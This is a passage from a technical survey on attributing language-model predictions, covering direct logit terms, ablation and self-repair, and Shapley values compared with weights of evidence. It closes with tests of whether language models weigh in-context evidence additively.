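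Part of the compensation comes from the final normalization, which divides by a smaller number once an output is missing. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the 2% of tokens where a head's term is largest, this offsets about 30% of the term on average. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% and consider the result a rough guide. They also describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, but they calculate it as a share of the head's term.

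More of the compensation comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's term in over 40% of the cases examined. Which neuron did this varied by prompt.

These experiments compare a model with and without a component, so they can't show whether the later components switch on in response to the loss or were opposing the removed component all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the signal gradually to find out. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers moved those neurons' activity in steps from its value on one statement towards its value on a matching statement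 with the opposite answer. For most of the later components they tested, the contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × dose

The dose is 1 in the intact model and −1 after a complete swap. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the components with negative slopes counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

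C already opposes B in the intact model, where it contributes −1.2, and removing B only ends that opposition. On this account, most apparent repair is the loss of opposition that was already present. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies a different kind of backup, units that do little until the main components are removed. It identifies these units by measuring how much their ablation effects grow after that removal. Such a unit could have a term and a total effect near zero in the intact model and still preserve the answer when the main components are removed.

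Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalization. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads and measured single logits, while Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons and measured the difference between the "true" and "false" logits. Rescaling usually affects that difference less than it affects a single logit.

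If the response depends on the dose, the total effect depends on what replaces the component. Setting a neuron to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt gives different doses, and the dose from setting it to zero also varies from prompt to prompt. Premise 4 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement.

### Sign errors in mathematics

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, compared terms with removals in much larger models. They had Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B compute determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrate by parts. The models sometimes wrote a single wrong sign in otherwise correct working. In one solution, Qwen wrote a minus where a plus was correct and got 323 instead of 83.

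The researchers collected 3,253 correct and incorrect solutions. They replayed each one up to the sign in question and measured the log-odds of the sign the model had written over the other sign. The table shows the results for wrong signs in determinants. The terms come from a first batch of solutions and the drops from a second, except the drop for Phi's head, which also comes from the first.

| Model | Largest head term | Largest MLP-layer term | Largest drop, one head | Largest drop, one MLP layer | Drop, five MLP layers |
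|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.00 | 2.89 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 1.24 |
| Mistral | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Phi | 2.89 | 1.72 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Llama | −0.53 | 3.06 | 0.03 | 1.79 | 4.25 |
| Qwen | 0.36 | 1.12 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 2.52 |

The researchers removed the whole output of the heads, except in Llama and Qwen, where they replaced it with an average. For the MLP layers, they removed only the part of the output along the direction that separates minus from plus.

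A head's term could be much larger or smaller than the effect of removing it. One head in Phi had a term of 2.89, larger than that of any MLP layer in the model, but removing it lowered the log-odds by only 0.46, and this effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. In Gemma, the late heads had terms of almost exactly zero, but on integration by parts, removing one of them lowered the log-odds of the wrong sign by 0.45, and removing its neighbour raised them by 0.51. The same two removals had effects of 1.01 and 1.36 in the first batch. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these heads act through later MLP layers, as A acts through B.

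In these tests, removing a single head never reversed the sign the model wrote, and disabling every head in an important layer of Qwen corrected none of 147 wrong signs.

The MLP layers mattered more, especially in groups. In Qwen, removing only the most important of the five layers lowered the log-odds by 0.46, and removing only the next lowered the log-odds by 0.42. The five individual effects could add up to at most 2.14, but removing all five layers together lowered the log-odds by 2.52. The layers seem to compensate for one another, so removing them one at a time underestimates their combined effect. In Phi, removing the five layers the researchers had identified lowered the log-odds by 0.19, compared with an average of 2.70 for five random layers.

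Many of the late layers' terms also don't look like evidence about the problem. One layer in Qwen pushes toward a minus even when the model writes a plus, which makes it more like a prior than an observation. One in Llama pushes toward whichever sign the model writes. The researchers describe it as amplifying a choice earlier layers have already made, so its term strengthens the answer without adding evidence about the problem.

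Where a model writes the sign was also a poor guide to whether the researchers could change it. They subtracted the minus direction at a few late layers, at three times its normal strength. In the second batch, this reversed between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs, depending on the model and task. In Phi it reversed only about 4% on each task, although the preference for the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the network in at least 97% of its errors. Phi spread the decision over about 15 layers, and its median log-odds for a wrong sign in determinants were 17.8. A random direction of equal size reversed 1 of 923 signs across the whole experiment, so general disruption does not explain the successes in the other models.

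The intervention changed minus signs whether or not they were mistakes. In Llama's determinants, it also made 131 of 138 correct minus signs wrong, but none of the 72 correct plus signs.

### Removing many components at once

The sum of several components' terms can be larger than the drop in the logit when we remove those components together. Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest terms from the model with GPT-2 small's design, and the predicted token's logit fell by 42%, 50% or 47% of the sum, respectively. Oskin attributes the shortfall to self-repair, but some of it may also be due to normalization.

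Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimate the components' scores from the removals themselves. For a single image, they disable a random 5% or 10% of an image classifier's components, record the margin of the correct class over its strongest rival, and repeat this at least 50,000 times. They then use linear regression to fit

margin ≈ constant + sum of the scores of the components left in place

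They tested the scores on combinations of removals they had not used to fit the regression. The predicted and actual margins had an average correlation of 0.74 for a small classifier with 2,306 components and 0.65 for a larger one with 22,720. For the larger classifier, scores from removing one component at a time gave a correlation of only 0.34. An additive model can predict joint removals fairly well, but a correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variation.

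A model that fits well overall can also give a component a misleading score. If we fit such a model to all eight combinations of A, B and C, the scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the predictions correlate at 0.80 with the actual log-odds. C's score is positive because C adds 0.5 to the log-odds whenever A or B is missing, but in the intact model C lowers them by 0.7.

The scores are still useful for changing a model. Shah and colleagues used their scores to choose eight components of the larger classifier to disable. This cut its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and hardly changed its overall accuracy. They caution that disabling a component puts the network in an unusual state, so a score predicts the response to that particular disturbance.

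In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn a ranking of components by importance instead of a sum of contributions. At each training step, their method picks a random number k and mostly preserves the k components with the highest scores. It shifts the rest towards their values on a contrasting prompt, then adjusts the scores to keep the model's original answer. This produces a series of component sets, each contained in the next.

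This method leads a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked components at their original values and measures how much of the log-odds difference between the two prompts remains, averaged over sets of different sizes. A method that preserved exactly the full difference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components often produced a much larger difference than the whole model, perhaps because the method left out components that reduce the difference. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this can distort the score, and they add a second measure of how often the selected components preserve the model's choice. A ranking like this can identify a set of components that produces the answer, but it doesn't measure how much each one contributed.

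### The case for direct terms

Direct terms do exactly measure a narrower quantity, which is how much each component's output contributed at the last step, given what all the others wrote in that run. They show where the answer enters the stream. Total effects show what would change the answer, but not where it enters. A has a larger total effect than B, even though B is the component that writes the name to the output.

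Total effects also leave some questions open. Rushing and Nanda ask what a head's true effect would be if later components fully compensated for its loss. One could call the head either irrelevant or important but backed up, and removing it isn't enough to determine which description is better.

Direct terms can also be a good way to choose which components to test. In Oskin's model, removing components with the largest terms first changed the prediction after a median of 13 removals. Removing 128 this way changed nearly every prediction, while removing 128 at random changed at most 5%. The terms ranked the components well, even though they overstated the effect on the logit by about a factor of two. They also come from a single run of the model, whereas testing every component separately takes thousands of runs.

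The ranking is less reliable for deciding how many components to include. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find formulas to fit data, reports that direct logit attribution consistently selected larger sets of components than patching did. The cut-off was also arbitrary, and a different one could have changed the size of the sets considerably.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses the terms only to rank heads and does not assume that they add up to the effect of an intervention. It then tests the selected heads in two ways, by setting their outputs to zero and by replacing those outputs with averages from contrasting prompts. The two tests can disagree because the rest of the model may preserve an answer when the heads output zero but not when they carry the opposite signal.

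## Shapley values compared with weights of evidence

If we remove a model's components one at a time, the drops in log-odds usually don't add up to the total. Shapley values always add up to the total, because they average each component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. On the log-odds scale, a list of Shapley values looks like a list of weights of evidence, but each value measures a contribution to the difference between a prediction and a baseline, so it can be positive for an observation that has no bearing on the question.

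### The formula and its axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in the early 1950s to divide a payoff among people who cooperate. Suppose we know v(S), the payoff that any group S of players would earn on its own. We let the players join one by one and note how much each arrival changes the payoff. A player's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all N! orders of the N players:

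φ(i) = (1 / N!) × sum over all orders of [v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i)]

With two players, a and b, this becomes

φ(a) = ½ [v(a) − v(nobody)] + ½ [v(a and b) − v(b)]

To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list the axioms behind the formula. It is the only way to divide the whole payoff that also satisfies these:

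- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Dummy:** a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** if we add two games together, each player's shares in them add up too.

The additivity axiom is about adding the outputs of two models, not two pieces of evidence. Kumar and colleagues quote a game-theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Good's requirements for a weight of evidence were about how probable an observation is under each hypothesis. Shapley's axioms don't involve hypotheses, so numbers can satisfy all of them without measuring evidence.

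The formula requires a payoff for every group of features, but most models accept only complete inputs, so the analyst must choose how to fill in absent features. A conditional method uses values from cases that share the known values, while an interventional method inserts values from other cases whether or not they fit the known ones. (These are the data-true and model-true versions that Chen and colleagues compared.) The analyst must also choose the baseline, players and output. The baseline might be the whole population, a group of approved applicants or a single blank input. The players might be words, sentences or attention heads, and the output might be a probability or a log-odds.

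### A test with three results

A medical test comes out positive, inconclusive or negative, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for people with a condition, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for people without it. One person in a hundred has the condition, so the prior log-odds are log (0.01 / 0.99) = −4.595.

A positive result has a weight of evidence of log 8, or 2.08, and a negative result has a weight of −2.08. An inconclusive result is equally probable either way, so its weight is 0 and the patient's risk stays at 1%.

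Now let the output be the log-odds after the test, with the test result as the only feature and the whole population as the baseline. The Shapley value is then the patient's log-odds minus the population's average log-odds. About 10.7% of people test positive and 79.3% test negative, so the average weight of evidence is 2.079 × (0.107 − 0.793) = −1.427. The average log-odds are therefore −4.595 − 1.427 = −6.022.

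| Result | Log-odds afterwards | Weight of evidence | Shapley value (log-odds) | Shapley value (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −2.52 | 2.08 | 3.51 | +6.5 points |
| Inconclusive | −4.60 | 0 | 1.43 | 0 |
| Negative | −6.67 | −2.08 | −0.65 | −0.9 points |

Both methods reach the same log-odds from different starting points. For a positive result, adding the weight of evidence to the prior log-odds gives −4.595 + 2.079 = −2.516. Adding the Shapley value to the average log-odds gives −6.022 + 3.506 = −2.516.

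This patient's log-odds are higher than average because most people test negative and this patient didn't, and the credit of 1.43 for the inconclusive result correctly reflects that. But the result isn't evidence for or against the condition. If ten such tests, with independent errors, all came back inconclusive, and we filled in absent results at random from the population, the Shapley values would total 14.3 while the patient's risk remained 1%.

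Kumar and colleagues point out that the average output may not match any realistic case. Here, the average log-odds of −6.02 correspond to a risk of 0.24%, but the only possible risks after the test are 7.5%, 1% and 0.13%.

The Shapley values also depend on how common the condition is. If half the population had it, the average weight would be 0 and the Shapley values would equal the weights of evidence. A positive result on the same test would then have a Shapley value of 2.08 instead of 3.51.

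On the probability scale, the inconclusive result correctly gets 0, because the average risk after the test equals the prior risk. But these values depend on the prior too. A positive result adds 6.5 percentage points when the condition affects 1% of people and 39 points when it affects half of them.

The difference between the two measures extends to any additive model whose features are independent. For a linear model, Kumar and colleagues show that a feature with value x and coefficient β has a Shapley value of

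β × (x − average of x)

Each input's term in the model's own sum is βx. In an example from Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues, a logistic regression has two on-off inputs, each with a coefficient of 0.422. If the first is on and the second is off, their terms are 0.422 and 0. If each input is on half the time, their Shapley values are +0.211 and −0.211. The first input has the larger term, but the two Shapley values are equal in size. This difference in zero points could explain some of the poor rank correlations that Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues found between SHAP's scores and the models' own terms.

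We can make the Shapley value of a single observation equal its weight of evidence by changing the payoff v(S) to the log-odds given only the observations in S, so that v(∅) is the prior log-odds. The inconclusive test then gets a Shapley value of 0. Computing this payoff requires knowing how probable each combination of observations is under each hypothesis, which we can't get from a trained classifier alone.

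### What averaging over orders gains and hides

With that payoff, an observation's Shapley value is its chain-rule weight averaged over all orders. The three agreeing reports from one witness had weights of 1, 0.527 and 0.176 in order, in units of a single report's weight. Each has a Shapley value of 0.568.

Shapley values treat the reporters equally, don't require us to choose an order, and still add up to the correct total. But each report's value of 0.568 differs from both the 1 it contributes alone and the 0.176 we would lose by discarding one of the three.

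A report's Shapley value also depends on the other reports. If two reporters say "yes" and one says "no", each "yes" gets 0.921 and the "no" gets −0.842. The Shapley values for one case don't show that a "yes" would have counted differently in another.

Averaging also changes the credit in the normalization example, where two components wrote (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their frozen-scale terms were 0.849 and 1.131. Each component alone gives a log-odds of 1.414, and together they give 1.980. If we value an empty stream at zero, each gets

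½ × 1.414 + ½ × (1.980 − 1.414) = 0.990

The shares are equal, and so were the drops in log-odds when we removed each component. Setting the empty stream's value to zero is a choice, because without the tiny constant ε the formula would divide zero by zero.

A component can also have a nonzero Shapley value when its direct logit attribution term is 0, as it was for the component that wrote (0, 0, 12). If the rest of the stream is the only other player, this component's Shapley value is −0.746, the average of 0 (if it joins first) and −1.492 (if it joins last).

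In the chain where head B copies what head A found and layer C pushes back, the Shapley values add up but hide a change of sign:

| Component | Direct term | Drop if removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

C lowers the log-odds only when it is added after both A and B, which happens in a third of the orders, so its average contribution is slightly positive. Removing C would raise the log-odds, but someone who read the Shapley values as effects of removal would expect them to fall.

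Exact calculation also quickly becomes impossible as the number of components grows. Three components form 8 groups, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³, so for models of that size researchers have to estimate Shapley values from a sample of groups.

### More than two answers

A Shapley value is a single number, which suits a choice between two answers. With more answers, analysts often calculate a separate set of values for each answer against the rest. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, instead give each feature one vector that covers all the answers. For three classes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the vector has two coordinates:

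first = (1/√2) × log (p₁ / p₂)

second = √(2/3) × log (√(p₁p₂) / p₃)

The first coordinate compares class 1 with class 2, and the second compares classes 1 and 2, taken together, with class 3. A Bayesian update shifts the point in these coordinates by a vector that doesn't depend on the prior. For example, an observation with probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 under the three classes shifts it by (0.49, 1.41).

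A feature's Shapley composition is the average shift in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over all orders of adding the features. Adding all the compositions to the average prediction gives the actual prediction. Noé and colleagues prove that this is the only division that satisfies the Shapley axioms in this space.

One example is a classifier that identifies the species of an iris from four measurements. For one flower it identified as versicolor, the shifts had lengths of 1.27 for petal width, 1.02 for petal length, 0.36 for sepal width and 0.28 for sepal length. The shift for petal length had a component of only about 0.01 in the direction of virginica, so it favoured versicolor over setosa and left virginica's relative standing almost unchanged. This would be harder to see in three separate lists, one for each species against the rest.

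The shifts for petal length and petal width pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99. The two measurements may carry overlapping information, since irises with long petals tend to have wide ones. But the algorithm used to calculate the shifts assumes independent features, so these results can't show how much the measurements overlap.

Shapley compositions handle more than two classes, but they still measure contributions from a baseline, the average prediction. If that average differs from the prior, a feature that favours none of the classes can still receive a nonzero contribution.

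### Features that depend on one another

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional methods a catch-22. Conditional methods need a model of how the features depend on each other, and their results change with the list of players. For example, two agreeing reports from the same witness together weigh 1.527, so each gets 0.764. If a database records the second report twice and we treat the copies as separate players, the first report's share falls to 0.685 and each copy gets 0.421. The second report then gets 0.842 in total, although the duplicate adds no information.

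In a discrimination audit, if a protected characteristic always coincides with another feature, its apparent influence depends on whether the analyst counts them as one player or two.

Interventional methods assign zero contribution to a feature that the model ignores, but they feed the model impossible inputs. Suppose a third feature is always the product of the first two. Holding the first two fixed while drawing the third from other cases breaks that rule, and the model's output on such inputs may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminated against people on real inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the explanations made the models look fair.

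One remedy is to use only some of the orders. Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed placing causes before their effects, so that a feature that merely follows from another gets no credit. But this requires causal knowledge, and Kumar's group considers it a significant limitation that the results are so sensitive to how much of that knowledge the analyst has.

Weights of evidence have the same problem, because dependent observations also require a joint probability model and an order. The chain rule makes the order explicit, while a Shapley value averages over all possible orders.

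### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, in general, one can't safely infer from a positive Shapley value that raising the feature would raise the output, or from a value of zero that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged.

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. First, the shares must add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must get the share it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have these properties. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

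If a model has one feature, whose value is 1 in the case at hand and 0 in the baseline, the feature's share is the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Two models could both output x whenever the feature's value x is between 0.8 and 1.2, but at x = 0 the first could output 0 and the second 3. The feature's share would then be 1 in the first model and −2 in the second, even though raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by 0.1 in both.

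The theorem shows more generally that, for any behaviour near the input and any share, some model has both. A user who must choose between two descriptions of the model's local behaviour from the share alone is therefore not guaranteed to do better than a random guess. The result does not apply to linear models. It applies if the feature can vary over a range, the baseline includes values outside the region of interest, and the class of models includes piecewise linear functions of the required kind, as reasonably large neural networks do.

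Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that trained models behave better than the worst case such a theorem allows. First, in a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, the share and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time for certain baselines. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and moved features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at finding which direction would raise the output and which features mattered. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

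A defender of Shapley values can reply that these tests concern small changes, while a Shapley value compares the input with a baseline that may be far away. In an additive model, replacing a feature with random values from the baseline changes the output, on average, by exactly the feature's Shapley value. This is a fair reply to the charge that Shapley values are meaningless, but premise 4 still fails for models with interactions, as layer C shows. Bilodeau et al. recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs to find out how such changes affect its output.

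### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva define relevance logically. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set of features that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is irreducible if dropping any feature would lose that guarantee. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one gets exactly zero. A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that for any number of variables, there are true-or-false functions in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones.

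A small numerical model shows how this can happen. It has two on-off inputs, each on half the time:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 |
| On | Off | 1 |
| Off | On | 0 |
| Off | Off | 4 |

When both inputs are on, the first alone guarantees an output of 1, so it is relevant and the second is not. The average output is 1.5. Learning the first input before the second lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, while learning it after the second raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Its Shapley value is the average of −0.5 and +0.5, which is 0. Learning the second input lowers the expected output by 1 if it comes before the first and leaves the expected output unchanged if it comes after, so the second input's Shapley value is −0.5.

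*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that Shapley values go wrong because they average over sets of features that should not count. Not every set of features is a sensible starting point for explaining a prediction, whereas any group of partners in a business might really work together.

These examples prove that a ranking by Shapley value can't serve as a list of what guaranteed the output. The values may still be correct as averages, since learning that the second input is on does lower our estimate of the output when we don't yet know the first. The proofs don't show how often trained models behave like this.

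### Lost interactions

Shapley values divide the effect of a combination among its members. Suppose a film review is neutral without the words "never" and "fails". Either word alone lowers the log-odds of a positive review by 1, but "never fails" raises them by 1. The combination therefore adds 3 to what the separate words would predict:

1 = −1 − 1 + 3

Each word's Shapley value is its own −1 plus half of the 3, or +0.5. The two values correctly add up to 1, but they make both words look positive. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives this kind of example with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately scored "never" and "fails" as positive, while the paper's method, which looks for interactions, identified the double negative.

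In the same arithmetic, redundancy appears as a negative interaction. Each of the three reports has an effect of 1 on its own, each pair has an interaction of −0.473, and all three together have an interaction of +0.122. A report's Shapley value is its own effect, plus half the interaction of each of the two pairs it belongs to, plus a third of the three-way interaction: 1 − 0.473 + 0.041 = 0.568.

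Kang and colleagues also studied a mistake by GPT-4o mini. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Given the statement that you should not pull it, the model still answered "False" 92.1% of the time. When they explained the log-odds of "True" over "False", SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". Their method found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

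Another approach is to score groups of features that work together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. If "never fails" were one player, the list would show a single +1. But a person or an algorithm then has to find the right groups, which again means choosing the players.

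### How much the first-order terms capture

How serious these losses are depends on how much of a model's output comes from interactions. Researchers often test this by hiding random parts of an input many times and fitting a first-order model, which is a sum of one term per part. They then measure R², the share of the variation that the first-order model explains on new trials. A perfect fit scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

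Kang and colleagues found that adding interactions improved the reconstruction of language models' outputs by up to about 20%. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reported average gains of about 15% to 25% across four datasets. The first-order fit levelled off as they ran the model more often, so its lower accuracy was not due to a lack of data. With about 200 coefficients, their method matched its full accuracy on film reviews and image captions, although the reviews contained hundreds of words.

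Shapley values used as a first-order model did much worse, with an R² that could fall below 0. They add up to the correct total for the complete input, but they aren't guaranteed to be accurate when parts are missing. In the review example, they predict +0.5 for "never" without "fails", but the correct figure is −1.

Butler and colleagues used a logit as the output only for the film reviews. For the other datasets they used measures such as how predictable the original answer remained, so their gains don't directly measure interactions in log-odds. They also switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions accounted for much more of the variation in the last layers than in the first, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

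*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) writes the log-odds of one token against all others as a sum of effects. Each effect appears only when certain words occur together, or only when at least one of them occurs. In one prompt, "virtually" and "virginia" together added 0.19 to the log-odds of the token "min". A list with one number per word could not show such combined effects. The paper reports that 50 to 150 effects typically describe a prompt, although twenty words could form over a million combinations. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses the same kind of sum to study why rewording a prompt changes a model's answer.

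First-order terms can do better inside the model. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of learned features. In their main experiments, they took the 16 most active features for each prompt, removed random subsets of them and measured the model's response. The first-order fit left some variation unexplained in all 57 settings, but often not much. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it typically left 2.2% unexplained.

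That share depends on how we divide the vector. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 features with random mixtures of them that had the same total, the share rose to 12.0%. The learned features did better than the mixtures in all 18 comparisons. Adding pairs of features raised the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of subsets from 0.978 to 0.996. When they combined features to steer the model on difficult exam questions, the correlation was only 0.587 without pairs and 0.779 with them.

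*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how well a sum of separate effects predicts the log-odds between two answers. The study varied parts of the prompt and fitted one effect for each choice of wording or content in each position, across 16 models. On new prompts, the median R² was about 0.75, which means the typical error was half as large as the typical variation between prompts. Nine in ten results lay between 0.54 and 0.93. The fitted sums also often predicted the log-odds well for prompts far outside the range of the random prompts used for fitting.

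So a sum of separate effects can approximate a language model's log-odds well, at least for prompts like these. But Boix-Adsera and Tessler deliberately varied only text that had no bearing on the question, such as the wording of an unrelated story, so the correct weight of evidence for each of those choices was zero, even though their effects added up well.

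## Whether language models weigh their input as additive evidence

When researchers varied the wording of prompts, sums of separate effects predicted the models' log-odds well, but none of the varied text had any bearing on the question. To test whether a model weighs evidence, researchers have to vary items that do bear on the answer, preferably items whose correct weight they can calculate. These tests split the log-odds among parts of the input rather than among the model's components. If each example, report or letter in a prompt has a weight, researchers can check whether the weights add up to the model's log-odds and whether they are correct.

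### Prior odds plus examples

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's behaviour as a belief that starts from prior odds and shifts as examples accumulate. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and five personas, such as a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it would say a given statement. Up to 128 similar questions came first, each answered as someone with that persona would answer. The persona's answer was "yes" for only half of the statements, so the model couldn't match it by always answering "yes".

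The researchers also used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity in one layer. They obtained the vector by running the model on two contrasting sets of texts and subtracting the average activity on one set from the average on the other. With N examples and a steering strength of m, their equation is

log-odds of the persona's answer = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

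Here b is the prior log-odds, a × m is the shift from steering, and the last term is the evidence from the examples. The researchers estimate a, b, γ and α from the model's answers.

If the examples were conditionally independent and equally informative, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, but the exponent makes it grow more slowly. Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the evidence equals the square root of N. Four examples then add 2 to the log-odds, nine add 3, and the 36th example by itself adds 0.08. The persona's answer reaches even odds at 36 examples, or at 16 if steering adds 2 to the log-odds.

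Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation by fitting it at some steering strengths and predicting the model's probabilities at others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities. The equation did about as well on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The correlation was 0.96 on a task without personas, in which the examples switched the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. It was 0.87 for traits the model already tended to show.

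These correlations somewhat overstate the fit. They compare probabilities, and near certainty even a large error in the log-odds barely changes the probability. The persona's answer also typically went from unlikely to almost certain as examples were added, and any smooth S-shaped curve would capture much of that rise.

The equation describes averages over 100 random selections of examples at each setting, so it doesn't give the weight of any particular example. Because every example favoured the persona, the main experiments didn't test whether contrary examples would subtract evidence. The equation also holds only for moderate steering, since very strong steering pushed the answers back towards 50%, even after many examples.

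Calling steering a change in the prior is also an interpretation. Bigelow and colleagues choose it because steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the input, but an extra piece of independent evidence with a weight of a × m would produce the same shift.

A good fit reveals even less about mechanism, and Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a model carries out such updating. They took the slower growth of evidence from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, in which Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on tasks such as predicting the next ball from an urn. A Bayesian formula with three free parameters predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. The formula did not use the transformers' weights, so it would fit any network with the same outputs equally well, even if that network's components worked differently.

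The urn task also shows that slower growth can be correct. Suppose we know nothing about the mix of colours in an urn and put each ball back after drawing it. The log-odds that the next ball is red rather than blue are

log [(red balls drawn + 1) / (blue balls drawn + 1)]

The first red ball adds 0.69 to the log-odds, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29. Each draw adds less than the one before because all the draws are evidence about the same unknown mix. Bigelow and colleagues have no such calculation for personas, so their equation can't show whether the model gives the examples too much weight or too little.

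### Reports with a known answer

Shao and colleagues provide the missing standard with 2,976 problems whose correct answers can be calculated, because each prompt states the prior and all the other probabilities. The problems extend the example of the witness and three reporters to two sources with three reports each. In every problem, each report has a 0.65 probability of being right. The dependence between reports from the same source ranges from 0, where they err independently, to 1, where they always agree.

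The researchers summarized each model's answers with the formula

log-odds = c × prior log-odds + 0.619 × (w₃ × U + w₂ × S)

The number 0.619 is the weight of a single report. U is the number of sources whose reports all say "yes" minus the number whose reports all say "no". S is the corresponding difference for sources whose reports split two to one. The correct answers fit this formula exactly. Evidence adds across the two conditionally independent sources, but individual reports don't each add a fixed amount.

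The table shows w₃, the weight of three agreeing reports in units of one report, at the two middle levels of dependence.

| Dependence | Correct | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.700 | 1.702 | 2.640 | 0.672 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.274 | 1.275 | 2.177 | 0.782 |

Opus and Sol weighed their input as additive evidence on these problems. Their weights were almost exactly right, and the formula matched their log-odds to within 0.008. All but three of their 5,952 answers were within 0.001 of the correct probability.

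Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. Even at full dependence, where the second and third reports add nothing, it counted three reports as 2.9. More than half of Luna's answers repeated the prior, and on average its log-odds moved only 28% as far as the evidence warranted. The formula fitted these two models less well, with errors of about 0.3 to 0.5 at the middle levels.

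The comparison is between reasoning settings as well as models, because Opus and Sol reasoned briefly before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off. Haiku could still write out some working in its answer. When it was told not to in a later run, the number of its answers within 0.001 of the correct probability fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

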